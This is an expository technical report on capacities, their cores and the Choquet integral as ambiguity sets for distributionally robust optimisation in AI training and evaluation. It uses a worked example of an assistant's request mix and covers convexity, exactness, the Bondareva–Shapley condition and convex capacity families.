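# The core of a capacity as an ambiguity set for training and evaluating AI systems

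## Ambiguity sets, capacities and the core

A capacity assigns each event a minimum probability, and its core is the set of all probability distributions that respect those minimums. The idea grew out of potential theory and cooperative game theory, and economists later used it to describe choice when the odds are unknown. In machine learning, the core can stand in for a single distribution that the developer does not know.

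Developers face that ignorance in both training and testing. They often cannot measure directly how good an answer is, so they fit a reward model (a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer) to a set of human judgements. They then train the main system to score well on the reward model. The main system soon produces answers unlike the ones people judged, and the reward model's scores for these may be wrong. In testing, developers average a score over a fixed set of tasks, but users bring a different mix. In both cases, developers optimise or report an average whose weights are partly guesswork.

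### Expected loss and the ambiguity set

Write s for whatever the developer does not control, such as the kind of request that arrives, and θ for the model's settings. The loss ℓ(θ, s) is a number that is larger when things go worse. If P is the distribution of s, the expected loss is

E_P[ℓ(θ, s)] = Σ P(s) · ℓ(θ, s), summed over all outcomes s.

Ordinary training looks for the θ that makes this small under one distribution, usually the one the data suggest. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) puts an ambiguity set 𝒫, a set of distributions that all count as possible, in place of the single P, and solves

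min over θ of [ max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ℓ(θ, s)] ].

Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022), in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place distributionally robust optimisation between two older methods. If the ambiguity set 𝒫 contains only the true distribution, the problem is ordinary stochastic optimisation. If 𝒫 contains every distribution on the possible outcomes, only the worst outcome matters, and the problem is classical robust optimisation. The result therefore depends heavily on which 𝒫 the developer picks.

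From here on, this report uses an invented example in which an assistant receives three kinds of requests: routine (a), difficult (b) and hostile (c). The developer estimates their shares from past traffic as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which is the reference distribution P. The assistant's losses on the three kinds are 0, 1 and 4, so its mean loss is 0.5·0 + 0.3·1 + 0.2·4 = 1.1. A more cautious version of the assistant loses 1.2 on every kind of request. The first version is better by mean loss under P.

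### Capacity, conjugate and core

A capacity ν gives each event A a number ν(A) between 0 and 1. Oyama (2023), in *Choquet Integral*, states the conditions for a finite list of outcomes: the impossible event gets 0, the certain event gets 1, and ν(A) ≤ ν(B) whenever A is contained in B. On infinite spaces, a capacity must also satisfy a continuity condition. An ordinary probability meets all of these conditions, but a capacity need not be additive, so the values of two mutually exclusive events need not sum to the value of their union. This meaning is unrelated to a model's "capacity" in learning theory, which is how rich a family of functions the model can fit.

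Here ν(A) is always a lower bound: the probability of A is at least ν(A). The matching upper bound is the conjugate capacity,

ν̄(A) = 1 − ν(not A),

since if "not A" has probability at least 0.3, A can have at most 0.7. The core collects the distributions that respect the bounds:

core(ν) = { P : P(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A }.

Asking for P(A) ≤ ν̄(A) for every event gives the same set.

Suppose the developer trusts the traffic estimate only 80 per cent and sets ν(A) = 0.8·P(A) for every event except the certain one, whose value must stay 1. Statisticians call the resulting set ε-contamination, here with ε = 0.2. It is one modelling choice among many.

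| Event | P | ν (lower bound) | ν̄ (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| b | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| c | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| a or b | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| a or c | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| b or c | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| a, b or c | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The lower bounds for a, b and c sum to 0.8. The missing 0.2 is probability that the developer declines to place anywhere. A distribution belongs to the core if it gives at least 0.40 to a, 0.24 to b and 0.16 to c (the bounds on pairs then hold automatically), and it may spread the remaining 0.2 as it likes. These distributions form a triangle whose corners put all of the spare 0.2 on one kind of request:

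- (0.60, 0.24, 0.16), with expected loss 0.88
- (0.40, 0.44, 0.16), with expected loss 1.08
- (0.40, 0.24, 0.36), with expected loss 0.24·1 + 0.36·4 = 1.68

Expected loss is linear in the probabilities, so its maximum over the triangle is at a corner, where it equals 1.68. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) gives a closed formula for contamination, (1 − ε) times the mean plus ε times the largest loss, which yields the same value, 0.8·1.1 + 0.2·4 = 1.68. The cautious assistant still loses 1.2 under every distribution in the core, so it ranks higher under DRO, reversing the earlier ranking.

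Every core is a credal set, the term in imprecise probability theory for a closed convex set of distributions, but not every credal set is a core. For example, the set of all distributions in which difficult and hostile requests are equally likely and routine ones have a share between 0.4 and 0.6 is closed and convex, but minimum probabilities for events cannot express the equality. The tightest lower bounds that hold throughout the set also admit (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), where difficult and hostile requests are not equally likely. A developer who expresses this kind of knowledge as a capacity therefore loses part of it. A capacity can also have an empty core, meaning that no distribution satisfies it, as when ν(a) = ν(b) = 0.6 for disjoint a and b.

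### The Choquet integral

Finding the worst case by listing corners soon becomes hopeless as outcomes multiply. The Choquet integral is an expectation taken directly with a capacity, and it needs only a sort. Arrange the outcomes so that X(s₁) ≤ X(s₂) ≤ … ≤ X(sₙ). In Oyama's finite form the integral is

∫X dν = X(s₁) + Σ (X(sₖ) − X(sₖ₋₁)) · ν({sₖ, …, sₙ}), summed over k = 2, …, n.

The formula starts from the lowest value of X and adds each step up to the next value, weighted by the capacity of the event that X is at least that next value. If ν is an ordinary probability, the result is the ordinary mean. In the example, the step from 0 to 1 has weight P(b or c) = 0.5 and the step from 1 to 4 has weight P(c) = 0.2, so the formula gives 1·0.5 + 3·0.2 = 1.1, which is the ordinary mean.

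For the worst case of a loss, the weights must come from the upper bounds:

∫ℓ dν̄ = 0 + (1 − 0)·ν̄(b or c) + (4 − 1)·ν̄(c) = 0.60 + 3·0.36 = 1.68.

This equals the maximum over the core. Regrouping the sum gives the value 4 a total weight of 0.36, the value 1 a weight of 0.60 − 0.36 = 0.24, and the value 0 a weight of 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. These weights are the third corner of the triangle, so sorting the losses gives the worst distribution as well as the worst expected loss. The two numbers are equal for every loss when ν is convex, as it is here, meaning that ν(A∪B) + ν(A∩B) ≥ ν(A) + ν(B) for all events A and B.

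Which capacity goes into the integral depends on whether large values are good or bad, and mistakes are easy because papers differ. The convention from here on is:

- **Rewards**, where small values are bad: integrate with ν, aiming at the minimum over the core.
- **Losses**, where large values are bad: integrate with ν̄, aiming at the maximum over the core.

The integral of the rewards with ν is the negative of the integral of the losses with the conjugate ν̄, since ∫(−X) dν = −∫X dν̄. If the assistant's rewards are 0, −1 and −4, the integral with ν is −4 + 3·ν(a or b) + 1·ν(a) = −4 + 3·0.64 + 0.40 = −1.68. Integrating the losses with ν by mistake gives 1·0.40 + 3·0.16 = 0.88. This is the best case over the core, and the mistake is not visible in the arithmetic.

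### Where the ideas came from

Gustave Choquet, a French mathematician, came to capacities from electrostatics, where the capacity of a body measures how much charge it holds at a given potential. In *Theory of capacities* (1954), he began with the question of whether measuring the capacity of a complicated set from inside and from outside must give the same result, which Marcel Brelot and Henri Cartan had stressed was important. To answer it, he systematically studied set functions that are not additive, and proved that electrostatic capacity satisfies f(A∪B) + f(A∩B) ≤ f(A) + f(B). He used this to show that the two measurements agree for every Borel set. The inequality is the reverse of the one that defines convexity, so electrostatic capacity behaves like the upper bound ν̄. The memoir also contains conjugate set functions and the integral now named after him.

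A later theorem in Choquet's memoir gives a way to picture the contamination example. He showed that if a capacity f satisfies an infinite family of such inequalities, f(A) is the probability that a random set intersects A, and the conjugate is the probability that the set lies inside A. In the example, the random set is a single request drawn from P with probability 0.8, and the full list {a, b, c} with probability 0.2. The developer's doubt amounts to the 0.2 chance of observing the full list, which gives no information about the request. The set intersects {c} with probability 0.8·0.2 + 0.2 = 0.36, which is ν̄(c), and lies inside {c} with probability 0.8·0.2 = 0.16, which is ν(c).

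The core has a separate origin in the theory of bargaining. *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (Aumann, 1961) credits its first explicit definition to Donald Gillies, though John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had used it before. In a cooperative game, each coalition of players can secure a certain amount by itself. *Notes on N-Person Games VII* (Shapley, 1965) describes the core as the set of outcomes of the game that no coalition can block. The same idea applies to probability if we treat players as outcomes, coalitions as events, and a division of one unit of money as a probability distribution. A division is then in the core when every coalition receives at least what it could secure alone, which means P(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A. Shapley found that the cores of convex games have an especially regular structure.

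David Schmeidler joined the two lines to explain a puzzle about betting. In Oyama's version of the puzzle, which originally comes from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportion. People typically prefer a bet on red to a bet on green, yet prefer a bet on "green or blue" to one on "red or blue". No single probability fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than green and the second requires the opposite. Both choices fit a capacity with ν(red) = 1/3, ν(green) = ν(blue) = 0, ν(green or blue) = 2/3, and 1/3 for each of the other two pairs. For a prize of 10, the Choquet integrals are 10/3 for red against 0 for green, and 20/3 for "green or blue" against 10/3 for "red or blue". The core of this capacity is the set of all distributions that give red a probability of exactly 1/3, which is all the description of the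 urn reveals.

Schmeidler (1989) derived this kind of expected utility from axioms on preferences. In the same year, he and Itzhak Gilboa published a companion theory in which the decision maker holds a closed convex set of distributions and ranks each option by its lowest expected utility. In the working paper, *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) note that the two theories coincide when the capacity is convex and the set is its core, but that many sets of distributions are not the core of any capacity. They also connect the rule to Abraham Wald's minimax criterion in statistics, which is close to current DRO.

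DRO came from operations research. Rahimian and Mehrotra name Herbert Scarf as arguably the first to take this approach, in a problem about how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye gave it its present name much later, after robust optimisation had become a large field. *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2008) dates the surge of interest in robust optimisation to work of the late 1990s. Its opening example divides money among ten assets on the basis of 300 past monthly returns, and one of the methods it tries protects against every reweighting of the months in which no month's weight exceeds a fixed cap. This cap is an upper bound on probabilities, so the permitted reweightings form the core of a capacity. When Bertsimas and his colleagues disturbed the returns at random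 by up to 2 per cent, at least one robust portfolio always beat the portfolios computed as if the original data were exact. This was a single random trial, though they describe such results as typical.

### How far the idea is in use

Cores are common in machine learning, usually under other names. The best known belongs to conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst given fraction of cases. Chen and colleagues show how it relates to contamination, which adds a share ε of arbitrary probability, in the worst case all on the largest loss. CVaR instead deletes a share ε of the reference distribution where the loss is lowest. A ball in total variation distance allows both, because an adversary can move a share ε of the probability from anywhere to anywhere. With ε = 0.2, the assistant's worst-case loss is 1.375 under the CVaR set, 1.68 under contamination and 1.9 under total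 variation. All three sets are cores and use the same 20 per cent, so the percentage alone is a poor guide to how cautious a method is.

Much of modern DRO uses other sets. Chen and colleagues point to neighbourhoods built from f-divergences, a family of measures of how far one distribution is from another (the most familiar is the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and to neighbourhoods built from Wasserstein distances, which depend on how much probability must be moved and how far. Researchers like them because they often give smooth objectives that are convenient to optimise. Most of these neighbourhoods are not cores, although those built from total variation, which is an f-divergence, are.

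Most explicit work with capacities is in a smaller field, imprecise probabilistic machine learning. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) lists applications including classification, hypothesis testing, causal inference and continual learning. A typical capacity assigns each event the lowest probability given by any of several trained predictors. Chau and colleagues use the distance between such a capacity and its conjugate to measure how much a classifier does not know, and test whether this measure helps the classifier decide when to abstain. In the assistant example, the gap between ν̄ and ν is 0.2 for every event that is neither impossible nor certain.

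Chen and colleagues come closer to using a core as a training target. They treat a credal set as the ambiguity set in DRO and minimise the worst-case loss over it. They tested this on a simulated inventory problem with heavy-tailed demand, on California house prices, and on classifying online comments when the demographic mix shifts. Their method did better out of sample than classical DRO baselines and took less time to solve. These problems were convex, though, so a solver could find the true minimum, which isn't guaranteed when training a large neural network.

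## When the Choquet integral gives the worst case over the core

In the contamination example, sorting the losses gave the same worst case as listing the corners of the core. For some other capacities, the Choquet integral gives a worse value than any distribution in the core, and for others the core is empty, so there is no worst case to compute. Before using a capacity, a developer should check that it has a non-empty core, is exact, and is convex. Convexity implies exactness, which implies a non-empty core. Below, there are n possible outcomes and the outcome function X is a reward, so the worst case is a minimum and the integral uses ν.

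### A non-empty core

Suppose three analysts separately study the assistant's traffic, and each concludes that a different pair of request kinds makes up at least 0.7 of all requests. None of them sets a bound on a single kind, so ν is 0 for a, b and c, 0.7 for each pair and 1 for all three. This is a capacity, and the bounds on an event and its complement never sum to more than 1. Yet no distribution satisfies all the bounds. If a and b together make up at least 0.7, c is at most 0.3. The same reasoning limits a and b to at most 0.3 each, so the three shares cannot sum to 1.

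The general test uses balanced families of events. A family A₁, …, Aₘ is balanced if there are positive weights λ₁, …, λₘ such that, for each outcome, the weights of the events containing it sum to 1. Every partition is balanced, with all weights equal to 1. Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley proved independently in the 1960s that the core is non-empty exactly when

λ₁ν(A₁) + … + λₘν(Aₘ) ≤ 1 for every balanced family.

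If P is in the core, the left side is at most λ₁P(A₁) + … + λₘP(Aₘ), which equals 1 because each outcome's probability enters with total weight 1. The converse follows from linear programming duality. In the analysts' case, the three pairs form a balanced family with weights of 1/2, since each outcome lies in two of them. The sum is 0.5·(0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7) = 1.05, which exceeds 1, so the core is empty.

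The excess of 0.05 corresponds to a sure loss in betting. *n-Monotone Exact Functionals* (De Cooman, Troffaes and Miranda, 2008) uses the vocabulary of imprecise probability, in which a capacity with a non-empty core "avoids sure loss". Someone who would pay 0.7 for a ticket worth 1 if a given pair occurs will buy the tickets for all three pairs for 2.1. Exactly two of them pay out, whatever request arrives, so the buyer is certain to lose 0.1.

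This condition is not a practical test for a given game, as the survey *The core of games on ordered structures and graphs* (2013) concludes. *On the set of balanced games* (Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and Miranda, 2025) notes that it is enough to check the minimal balanced families, those with no smaller balanced family inside them. For three outcomes, that leaves five inequalities besides the trivial one. But *Enumerating Minimal Balanced Collections* (Bludov and Zuev, 2025) proves that the number of minimal families for n outcomes grows like 2^(n²−n+1)/n!, and researchers have listed them all only up to n = 7. It is better to solve a linear programme that finds non-negative numbers x(s) with the smallest possible total such that the numbers in each event A other than the certain one sum to at least ν(A). The core is non-empty exactly when that total is at most 1. For the analysts the total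 is 1.05, with 0.35 on each kind, so the core is empty. The programme has only n unknowns, but it has a constraint for nearly every event, and a short formula for ν does not remove the difficulty in general. *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set* (2008) shows that deciding whether the core is non-empty is co-NP-hard for broad classes of compactly described games.

Bounds that come from separate estimates are often inconsistent. *On the closest balanced game* (Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of four companies that estimate what each possible alliance would earn. The first three together would earn 95 and the fourth alone would earn 16, but all four together would earn only 100. The usual repair lowers every bound by the smallest equal amount that makes them consistent, and game theorists call the resulting core the least core. The paper instead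 allows unequal reductions and minimises the sum of the squared reductions. Its algorithm handles up to 20 players in a few seconds.

Both repairs lower the analysts' pair bounds from 0.7 to 2/3, and the core then contains a single distribution, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). In the simulations with the least-squares repair, a one-point core became more likely as the number of players grew. A one-point core is convenient for dividing a profit but close to useless as an ambiguity set, because the repaired capacity represents no uncertainty even though the estimates contradicted each other. A developer in this position should loosen the bounds well beyond the minimum or find out which estimate is wrong.

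### Exactness

If the analysts lower their pair bounds to 0.6, the core consists of all distributions in which no kind of request has probability above 0.4. The capacity still gives each single kind a lower bound of 0. But any two kinds have a combined probability of at most 0.8, so the third has at least 0.2, and no member of the core attains ν(a) = 0.

A capacity is exact if for every event A some P in the core has P(A) = ν(A). Replacing each ν(A) with the smallest P(A) in the core makes the capacity exact, and takes one linear programme per event. This leaves the core unchanged but can change the Choquet integral. With rewards 0, −1 and −4 for a, b and c, the integral under the analysts' loose bounds is −4 + 3·0.6 + 1·0 = −2.2. Tightening raises ν(a) to 0.2 and the integral to −2.0, which is the minimum over the core, reached at the distribution (0.2, 0.4, 0.4).

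### The convexity theorem

Exactness means that some member of the core attains the bound on each event, but different events may need different members. That is not enough for the Choquet integral of X, which uses the bounds on several events at once, namely "X is at least t" for each value t of X. These events are nested, and if a single member of the core attains the bounds on all of them, its expectation of X equals the integral. *Extended Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Choquet Beliefs* (2021) derives from a theorem of Shapley's that a compact convex set of distributions is the core of a convex capacity exactly when, for every nested sequence of events, one member gives every event in the sequence its lowest probability in the set.

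The central theorem follows. For a capacity ν with a non-empty core,

∫X dν = min over P in core(ν) of E_P[X] for every X, if and only if ν is convex.

De Cooman and colleagues credit Peter Walley with the proof that convexity is sufficient. For finitely many outcomes the argument is elementary.

Sort the outcomes so that X(s₁) ≤ … ≤ X(sₙ), and let Aₖ = {sₖ, …, sₙ} be the event that contains sₖ and everything after it, with Aₙ₊₁ empty. For any distribution Q, the ordinary mean has the same layered form as the Choquet integral:

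E_Q[X] = X(s₁) + Σ (X(sₖ) − X(sₖ₋₁)) · Q(Aₖ), summed over k = 2, …, n.

If Q is in the core, then Q(Aₖ) ≥ ν(Aₖ) for each k. The steps X(sₖ) − X(sₖ₋₁) are never negative, so E_Q[X] ≥ ∫X dν. This half of the argument doesn't use convexity. Whenever the core is non-empty, the integral is at or below the minimum of E_Q[X] over the core, so any error is pessimistic. *Search for Choquet-optimal paths under uncertainty* (Galand and Perny, 2012) uses the version of this bound for costs to discard routes early in a path search.

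It remains to find a member of the core whose expectation equals the integral. Start from the outcome with the highest reward and work down, giving each outcome the amount by which it raises the capacity:

P(sₖ) = ν(Aₖ) − ν(Aₖ₊₁).

These numbers are non-negative because ν never falls as events grow, and they sum to ν(A₁) = 1. By construction P(Aₖ) = ν(Aₖ) for every k, so the layered formula gives E_P[X] = ∫X dν.

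Convexity then guarantees that P is in the core. Take any event B and any outcome sₖ in B, and apply the convexity inequality to Aₖ₊₁ and B∩Aₖ. Their union is Aₖ and their intersection is B∩Aₖ₊₁, so

ν(Aₖ) − ν(Aₖ₊₁) ≥ ν(B∩Aₖ) − ν(B∩Aₖ₊₁).

The left side is P(sₖ), so summing over all outcomes in B gives P(B) on the left. On the right, each term cancels part of the next, leaving ν(B). Hence P(B) ≥ ν(B) for every event B, which completes the proof that the minimum equals the integral.

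For the converse, suppose the integral equals the minimum expectation over the core for every X. Minimum expectations satisfy min E[X + Y] ≥ min E[X] + min E[Y], because the left side uses one distribution for both X and Y, while the right side can use a different one for each. Let X be 1 on A and 0 elsewhere, and define Y the same way for B, so that their integrals are ν(A) and ν(B). X + Y is at least 1 on A∪B and equals 2 on A∩B, so its integral is ν(A∪B) + ν(A∩B). The inequality then becomes ν(A∪B) + ν(A∩B) ≥ ν(A) + ν(B), which is the definition of convexity. *A simple proof for the convexity of the Choquet integral* (2015) uses the same pair of functions in the mirror-image case of upper bounds.

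With infinitely many outcomes, the theorem still holds for bounded X, provided the core includes finitely additive probabilities, which are additive over finitely many disjoint events but perhaps not over infinitely many. Caprio (2024), in *Optimal Transport for ε-Contaminated Credal Sets*, explains why using total ignorance about a whole number. The set contains the distributions that put all probability on 1, on 2, on 3 and so on, but this sequence has no ordinary distribution as a limit. If the reward at k is 1/k, ordinary distributions can make the expected reward arbitrarily close to 0 but never equal to 0.

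### The Lovász extension and the cost of sorting

In combinatorial optimisation, the Choquet integral on a finite set is called the Lovász extension. An event can be written as a list of zeros and ones, one for each outcome, and a capacity assigns a number to each such list. The Lovász extension assigns values to all other lists of numbers, and it is linear on each region where the sort order stays the same. It is concave exactly when ν is convex. For losses the integral uses ν̄, and the worst-case loss is then a convex function of the individual losses. The greedy probabilities are the slopes of this function, so training can use them as gradient weights.

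For a convex capacity, computing the Choquet integral takes one sort, with about n·log n comparisons, and n evaluations of ν. The linear programme over the core would have nearly 2ⁿ constraints. Listing the core's corners can take even more work, because the greedy construction yields a corner for each of the n! orderings of the outcomes, though some corners coincide. In the contamination example, six orderings give only three corners, since the spare 0.2 always goes to the outcome with the lowest reward. The saving assumes that a formula supplies ν(A) on demand, because storing the capacity as a table takes 2ⁿ numbers.

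Convexity also makes it easier to check whether a distribution P is in the core, which requires that P(A) − ν(A) is not negative for any event A. When ν is convex, this difference is a submodular function of A, meaning that it satisfies the convexity inequality in reverse. Deza and Hall (2025) recall in *Sum of Squares Submodularity* that algorithms can minimise submodular functions in polynomial time, even though the number of events is exponential.

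### An exact capacity that is not convex

An exact capacity can fail to be convex only if there are at least four outcomes. For any P in the core, ν(A) + ν(B) ≤ P(A) + P(B) = P(A∪B) + P(A∩B). If some P in the core satisfies both P(A∪B) = ν(A∪B) and P(A∩B) = ν(A∩B), the convexity inequality holds for A and B. When A and B are disjoint or together cover everything, every P in the core satisfies one of these equalities, and exactness provides a P that satisfies the other. With three outcomes, any two events are disjoint, cover everything, or have one inside the other. *Weakly Consistent Extensions of Lower Previsions* (2018) uses the fact that exact capacities on three outcomes are convex.

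Now take four outcomes, a, b, c and d. Requests come from one of two groups, and the developer doesn't know which. One group produces a and b equally often, and the other produces c and d equally often. The two possible distributions are therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), and ν(A) is the smaller of the two probabilities of A.

| Events | ν |
|---|---|
| a; b; c; d | 0 |
| a or b; c or d | 0 |
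| a or c; a or d; b or c; b or d | 0.5 |
| any three outcomes | 0.5 |
| all four | 1 |

The capacity is exact, because each event's bound is its probability under one of the two groups. In the core, the events "a or c" and "b or d" must each have probability at least 0.5, and they are complementary, so each has exactly 0.5. The same holds for "a or d" and "b or c". Comparing P(a) + P(c) with P(a) + P(d) gives P(c) = P(d), and comparing P(a) + P(c) with P(b) + P(c) gives P(a) = P(b). Every member of the core therefore has the form (t/2, t/2, (1−t)/2, (1−t)/2) with t between 0 and 1. These are the mixtures of the two groups, and all of them satisfy the remaining bounds, so the core is exactly the set of these mixtures.

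Convexity fails, however, for A = {a, c} and B = {a, d}. Their capacities sum to 1, while the union {a, c, d} has 0.5 and the intersection {a} has 0. Let the rewards be 2 for a, 0 for b, and 1 for c and d. Under any mixture the expected reward is

2·t/2 + 0·t/2 + 1·(1−t) = 1.

The worst case over the core is 1, and so is the best case. The Choquet integral is

0 + (1 − 0)·ν(a, c or d) + (2 − 1)·ν(a) = 0.5 + 0 = 0.5.

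The core gives the right answer here, and the integral is too pessimistic. The 0.5 comes from the greedy construction, which takes the outcomes in the order a, d, c, b and gives them probabilities 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.5. This distribution puts half of the requests on b and none on a, although every mixture of the groups makes a and b equally likely. The integral combines the bound on {a}, which only the second group attains, with the bound on {a, c, d}, which only the first group attains, so no mixture of the groups attains both.

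No other capacity has a Choquet integral that equals the worst case over these mixtures for every reward function either. If a capacity μ did, the equality would hold for the reward that is 1 on an event A and 0 elsewhere, so μ(A) would equal ν(A) for every A.

### What to do when convexity fails

One way to find the worst case over the core is to solve a linear programme that minimises the expected reward subject to P(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A. De Cooman and colleagues also give the dual form, which chooses a constant and a non-negative weight for each event. The constant plus the weights of the events that occur must never exceed the reward X, and the programme maximises the constant plus the weighted sum of the events' capacities. In the two-group case, a reward of 1 on {a, c} plus a reward of 1 on {a, d} equals X, and the capacities sum to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The Choquet integral is the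 value of one particular combination, in which the events must be nested. Here those events are {a, c, d} and {a}, and their capacities sum to only 0.5.

The programme takes little compute to solve if the developer has set bounds on only a few events, since each bound is one constraint. Sorting can also work if the events with bounds include the impossible and the certain event, the union and intersection of any two of them also have bounds, and the bounds satisfy the convexity inequality. De Cooman and colleagues prove that the developer can then give every other event the largest bound among the listed events it contains, and the Choquet integral of the completed capacity is again the exact worst case. For partial information without this structure, Lehrer, in *A New Integral for Capacities*, defines a different integral, equivalent to a minimum over additive set functions whose totals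 need not be 1.

When the uncertainty starts as a short list of distributions, the simplest approach is to skip the capacity, compute the expectation under each distribution and take the lowest, as group-based robust training does. Caprio points out that the mixtures of a finite list are in general only part of the core of the corresponding capacity. Taking the minimum over the core instead of the list can therefore lower the result, and using the Choquet integral instead of that minimum can lower it again. In the two-group example, only the second step lowers it.

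The other option is to accept the looser bound. It is still a valid guarantee, so if the Choquet integral of the rewards is 0.5, no distribution in the core gives an expected reward below 0.5. But it is less reliable for choosing between systems. Suppose a second system always earns a reward of 0.8. The system above has the better worst case over the core, 1, but the integral ranks it lower because its integral is only 0.5. A developer who selects by the integral will sometimes reject the system with the better worst case because of a distribution outside the core.

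### The cost of checking convexity

Comparing every pair of events would take about 4ⁿ/2 comparisons. Fortunately a local version of the condition is equivalent. For every event S and any two outcomes i and j outside it,

ν(S∪{i, j}) − ν(S∪{j}) ≥ ν(S∪{i}) − ν(S),

so adding an outcome must raise the capacity of a larger event by at least as much. In *Is submodularity testable?* (2010), Seshadhri and Vondrák call each such group of four events a square and count n(n−1)/2 · 2ⁿ⁻² of them. The two-group example has 24 squares, of which four fail. With 20 outcomes there are about 50 million, which a computer can check directly. With 30 there are about 117 billion.

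Sampling some of the squares reduces the number of queries, but not to a polynomial. Seshadhri and Vondrák gave a test that distinguishes submodular functions from those that would become submodular only if at least a fixed fraction of their values changed. It needs on the order of 2^(√n·log n) queries, which is far fewer than 2ⁿ but more than any polynomial. They asked whether a polynomial number could suffice. Palit and Yoshida (2026) proved in *Submodularity Is Barely Testable* that, for small enough fractions, every test needs at least 2^(√n/5) queries, even if it chooses each query based on earlier answers. The result also applies to convex capacities, because we can turn a submodular function into a convex capacity by reversing its sign, adding a large multiple of the number of outcomes in the event, and rescaling.

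This theorem has limited practical importance for a developer. With 10,000 outcomes, the lower bound is only about a million queries. Palit and Yoshida's hard cases also differ from submodular functions by at most 2¹⁻ⁿ at any event. A change that small in a capacity hardly affects a Choquet integral, which shifts by no more than the largest change in ν times the range of X. Palit and Yoshida also report that the number of queries need not depend on n if a test measures the average size of the violations rather than how many values are wrong. But the average can be small even when there is a large violation at the events that a particular reward function uses.

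Convexity can be easy to check when ν is given by a formula. Deza and Hall write a set function as a polynomial with one variable per outcome, equal to 1 if the outcome is in the event and 0 if not. A capacity is convex when all mixed second derivatives of this polynomial are non-negative at every event. If the polynomial has degree 2, these derivatives are constants, and it is enough to check the signs of n(n−1)/2 coefficients. At degree 3 they are linear, and each is smallest when the variables with negative coefficients are set to 1 and the rest to 0. From degree 4, the check includes minimising quadratic functions over zeros and ones and is co-NP-complete. Deza and Hall therefore try to write each derivative as a sum of squares, using a semidefinite programme whose size is polynomial if the degree of the squares is fixed. This proves that ν is convex if it works for every derivative,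 but ν may still be convex if it doesn't.

Most users avoid the check by choosing a family whose members are all convex. *Upper Entropy for 2-Monotone Lower Probabilities* (2026) lists several such families, including belief functions. A belief function spreads non-negative weights m over events and sets ν(B) to the total weight of the events inside B. It is convex because any event inside A or inside B is also inside A∪B, and any event inside both is also inside A∩B, so the left side of the inequality counts every weight at least as often as the right. Contamination belongs to this family, with weight 0.8·P(s) on each single outcome and 0.2 on the full list of outcomes. Combining capacities can destroy convexity. *Bounds on Choquet Risk Measures in Finite Product Spaces with Ambiguous Marginals* (2022) constructs a capacity on pairs of outcomes that has a non-empty core but is not convex,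 even though the capacity for one of the two coordinates is an ordinary probability. A developer who sets separate bounds for, say, the language and the topic of a request therefore has to check whether the joint capacity is convex.

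## Choosing a capacity and setting its size

A developer who picks from the families of convex capacities has to choose both a family and a size. The family determines which errors the core allows for, such as new kinds of requests or a new mix of familiar ones, and the size determines how large those errors can be. The size parameter means something different in each family, so the developer has to make the two choices together.

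### Families built from a reference distribution

In the table, P is the reference distribution, Q is a member of the core, R is any distribution, and A is any non-empty event.

| Family | Members of the core | Upper bound ν̄(A) | Worst-case expected loss | Error it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-contamination | Q = (1 − ε)·P + ε·R | (1 − ε)·P(A) + ε | (1 − ε)·mean + ε·largest loss | Foreign cases at deployment |
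| Likelihood-ratio bound | Q(A) ≤ P(A)/(1 − ε) | min{P(A)/(1 − ε), 1} | CVaR, the mean of the worst 1 − ε of cases | Junk in the reference data, or a new mix of familiar cases |
| Total variation | Q(A) ≤ P(A) + ε | min{P(A) + ε, 1} | (1 − ε)·CVaR + ε·largest loss | Both of the above |
| Concave distortion | Q(A) ≤ g(P(A)) | g(P(A)) | Spectral risk measure | Costly cases more common than estimated |
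| Possibility measure | Q(A) ≤ largest π(s) in A | Largest π(s) in A | Average over t of the largest loss where π(s) ≥ t | A known order of plausibility without probabilities |

The likelihood-ratio bound swaps the roles of P and Q in contamination. A distribution Q satisfies it exactly when P = (1 − ε)·Q + ε·R for some distribution R, so the foreign cases are in the reference data rather than in deployment. The bound also covers a new mix of familiar requests, provided that no kind of request becomes more than 1/(1 − ε) times as common as in the reference data. It doesn't protect against anything new, such as an attack that has never appeared in the logs. Such an attack has reference probability 0, so every distribution in the likelihood-ratio set gives it probability 0, while the other two sets allow it a probability of up to ε.

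In imprecise probability, the likelihood-ratio set is the core of the pari-mutuel model, which comes from horse betting. *Nearly-Linear uncertainty measures* (2019) describes a betting house that gives A the probability P(A) and sells a ticket on A for (1 + δ)·P(A), up to a maximum of 1. An ε of 0.2 corresponds to a mark-up δ of 25 per cent.

The first three upper bounds all have the form min{b·P(A) + c, 1}. The worst-case expected loss is then c times the largest loss plus (1 − c) times the mean loss over the worst (1 − c)/b of cases. The same work on nearly-linear measures studies a family of such bounds, the Vertical Barrier Model, which includes both contamination and the pari-mutuel model. With this model, a developer can set the two kinds of error separately, which Chen and colleagues list as a direction for future DRO work. If the assistant's logs may contain 20 per cent junk and deployment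 may add 5 per cent foreign requests, the worst case is 0.95·1.375 + 0.05·4 = 1.51. A total variation set with ε = 0.2 gives 1.9 because it assumes 20 per cent of each.

A distortion replaces the straight line with a curve. Let g be an increasing concave function with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1, and set ν̄(A) = g(P(A)). With g(t) = 2t − t², the upper bound on the probability of a hostile request is 0.36, and the upper bound for a difficult or hostile one is 0.75. The worst distribution is therefore (0.25, 0.39, 0.36), with an expected loss of 1.83. This is also the expected loss on the worse of two independent requests drawn from P, because the chance that at least one falls in an event of probability t is 1 − (1 − t)² = 2t − t².

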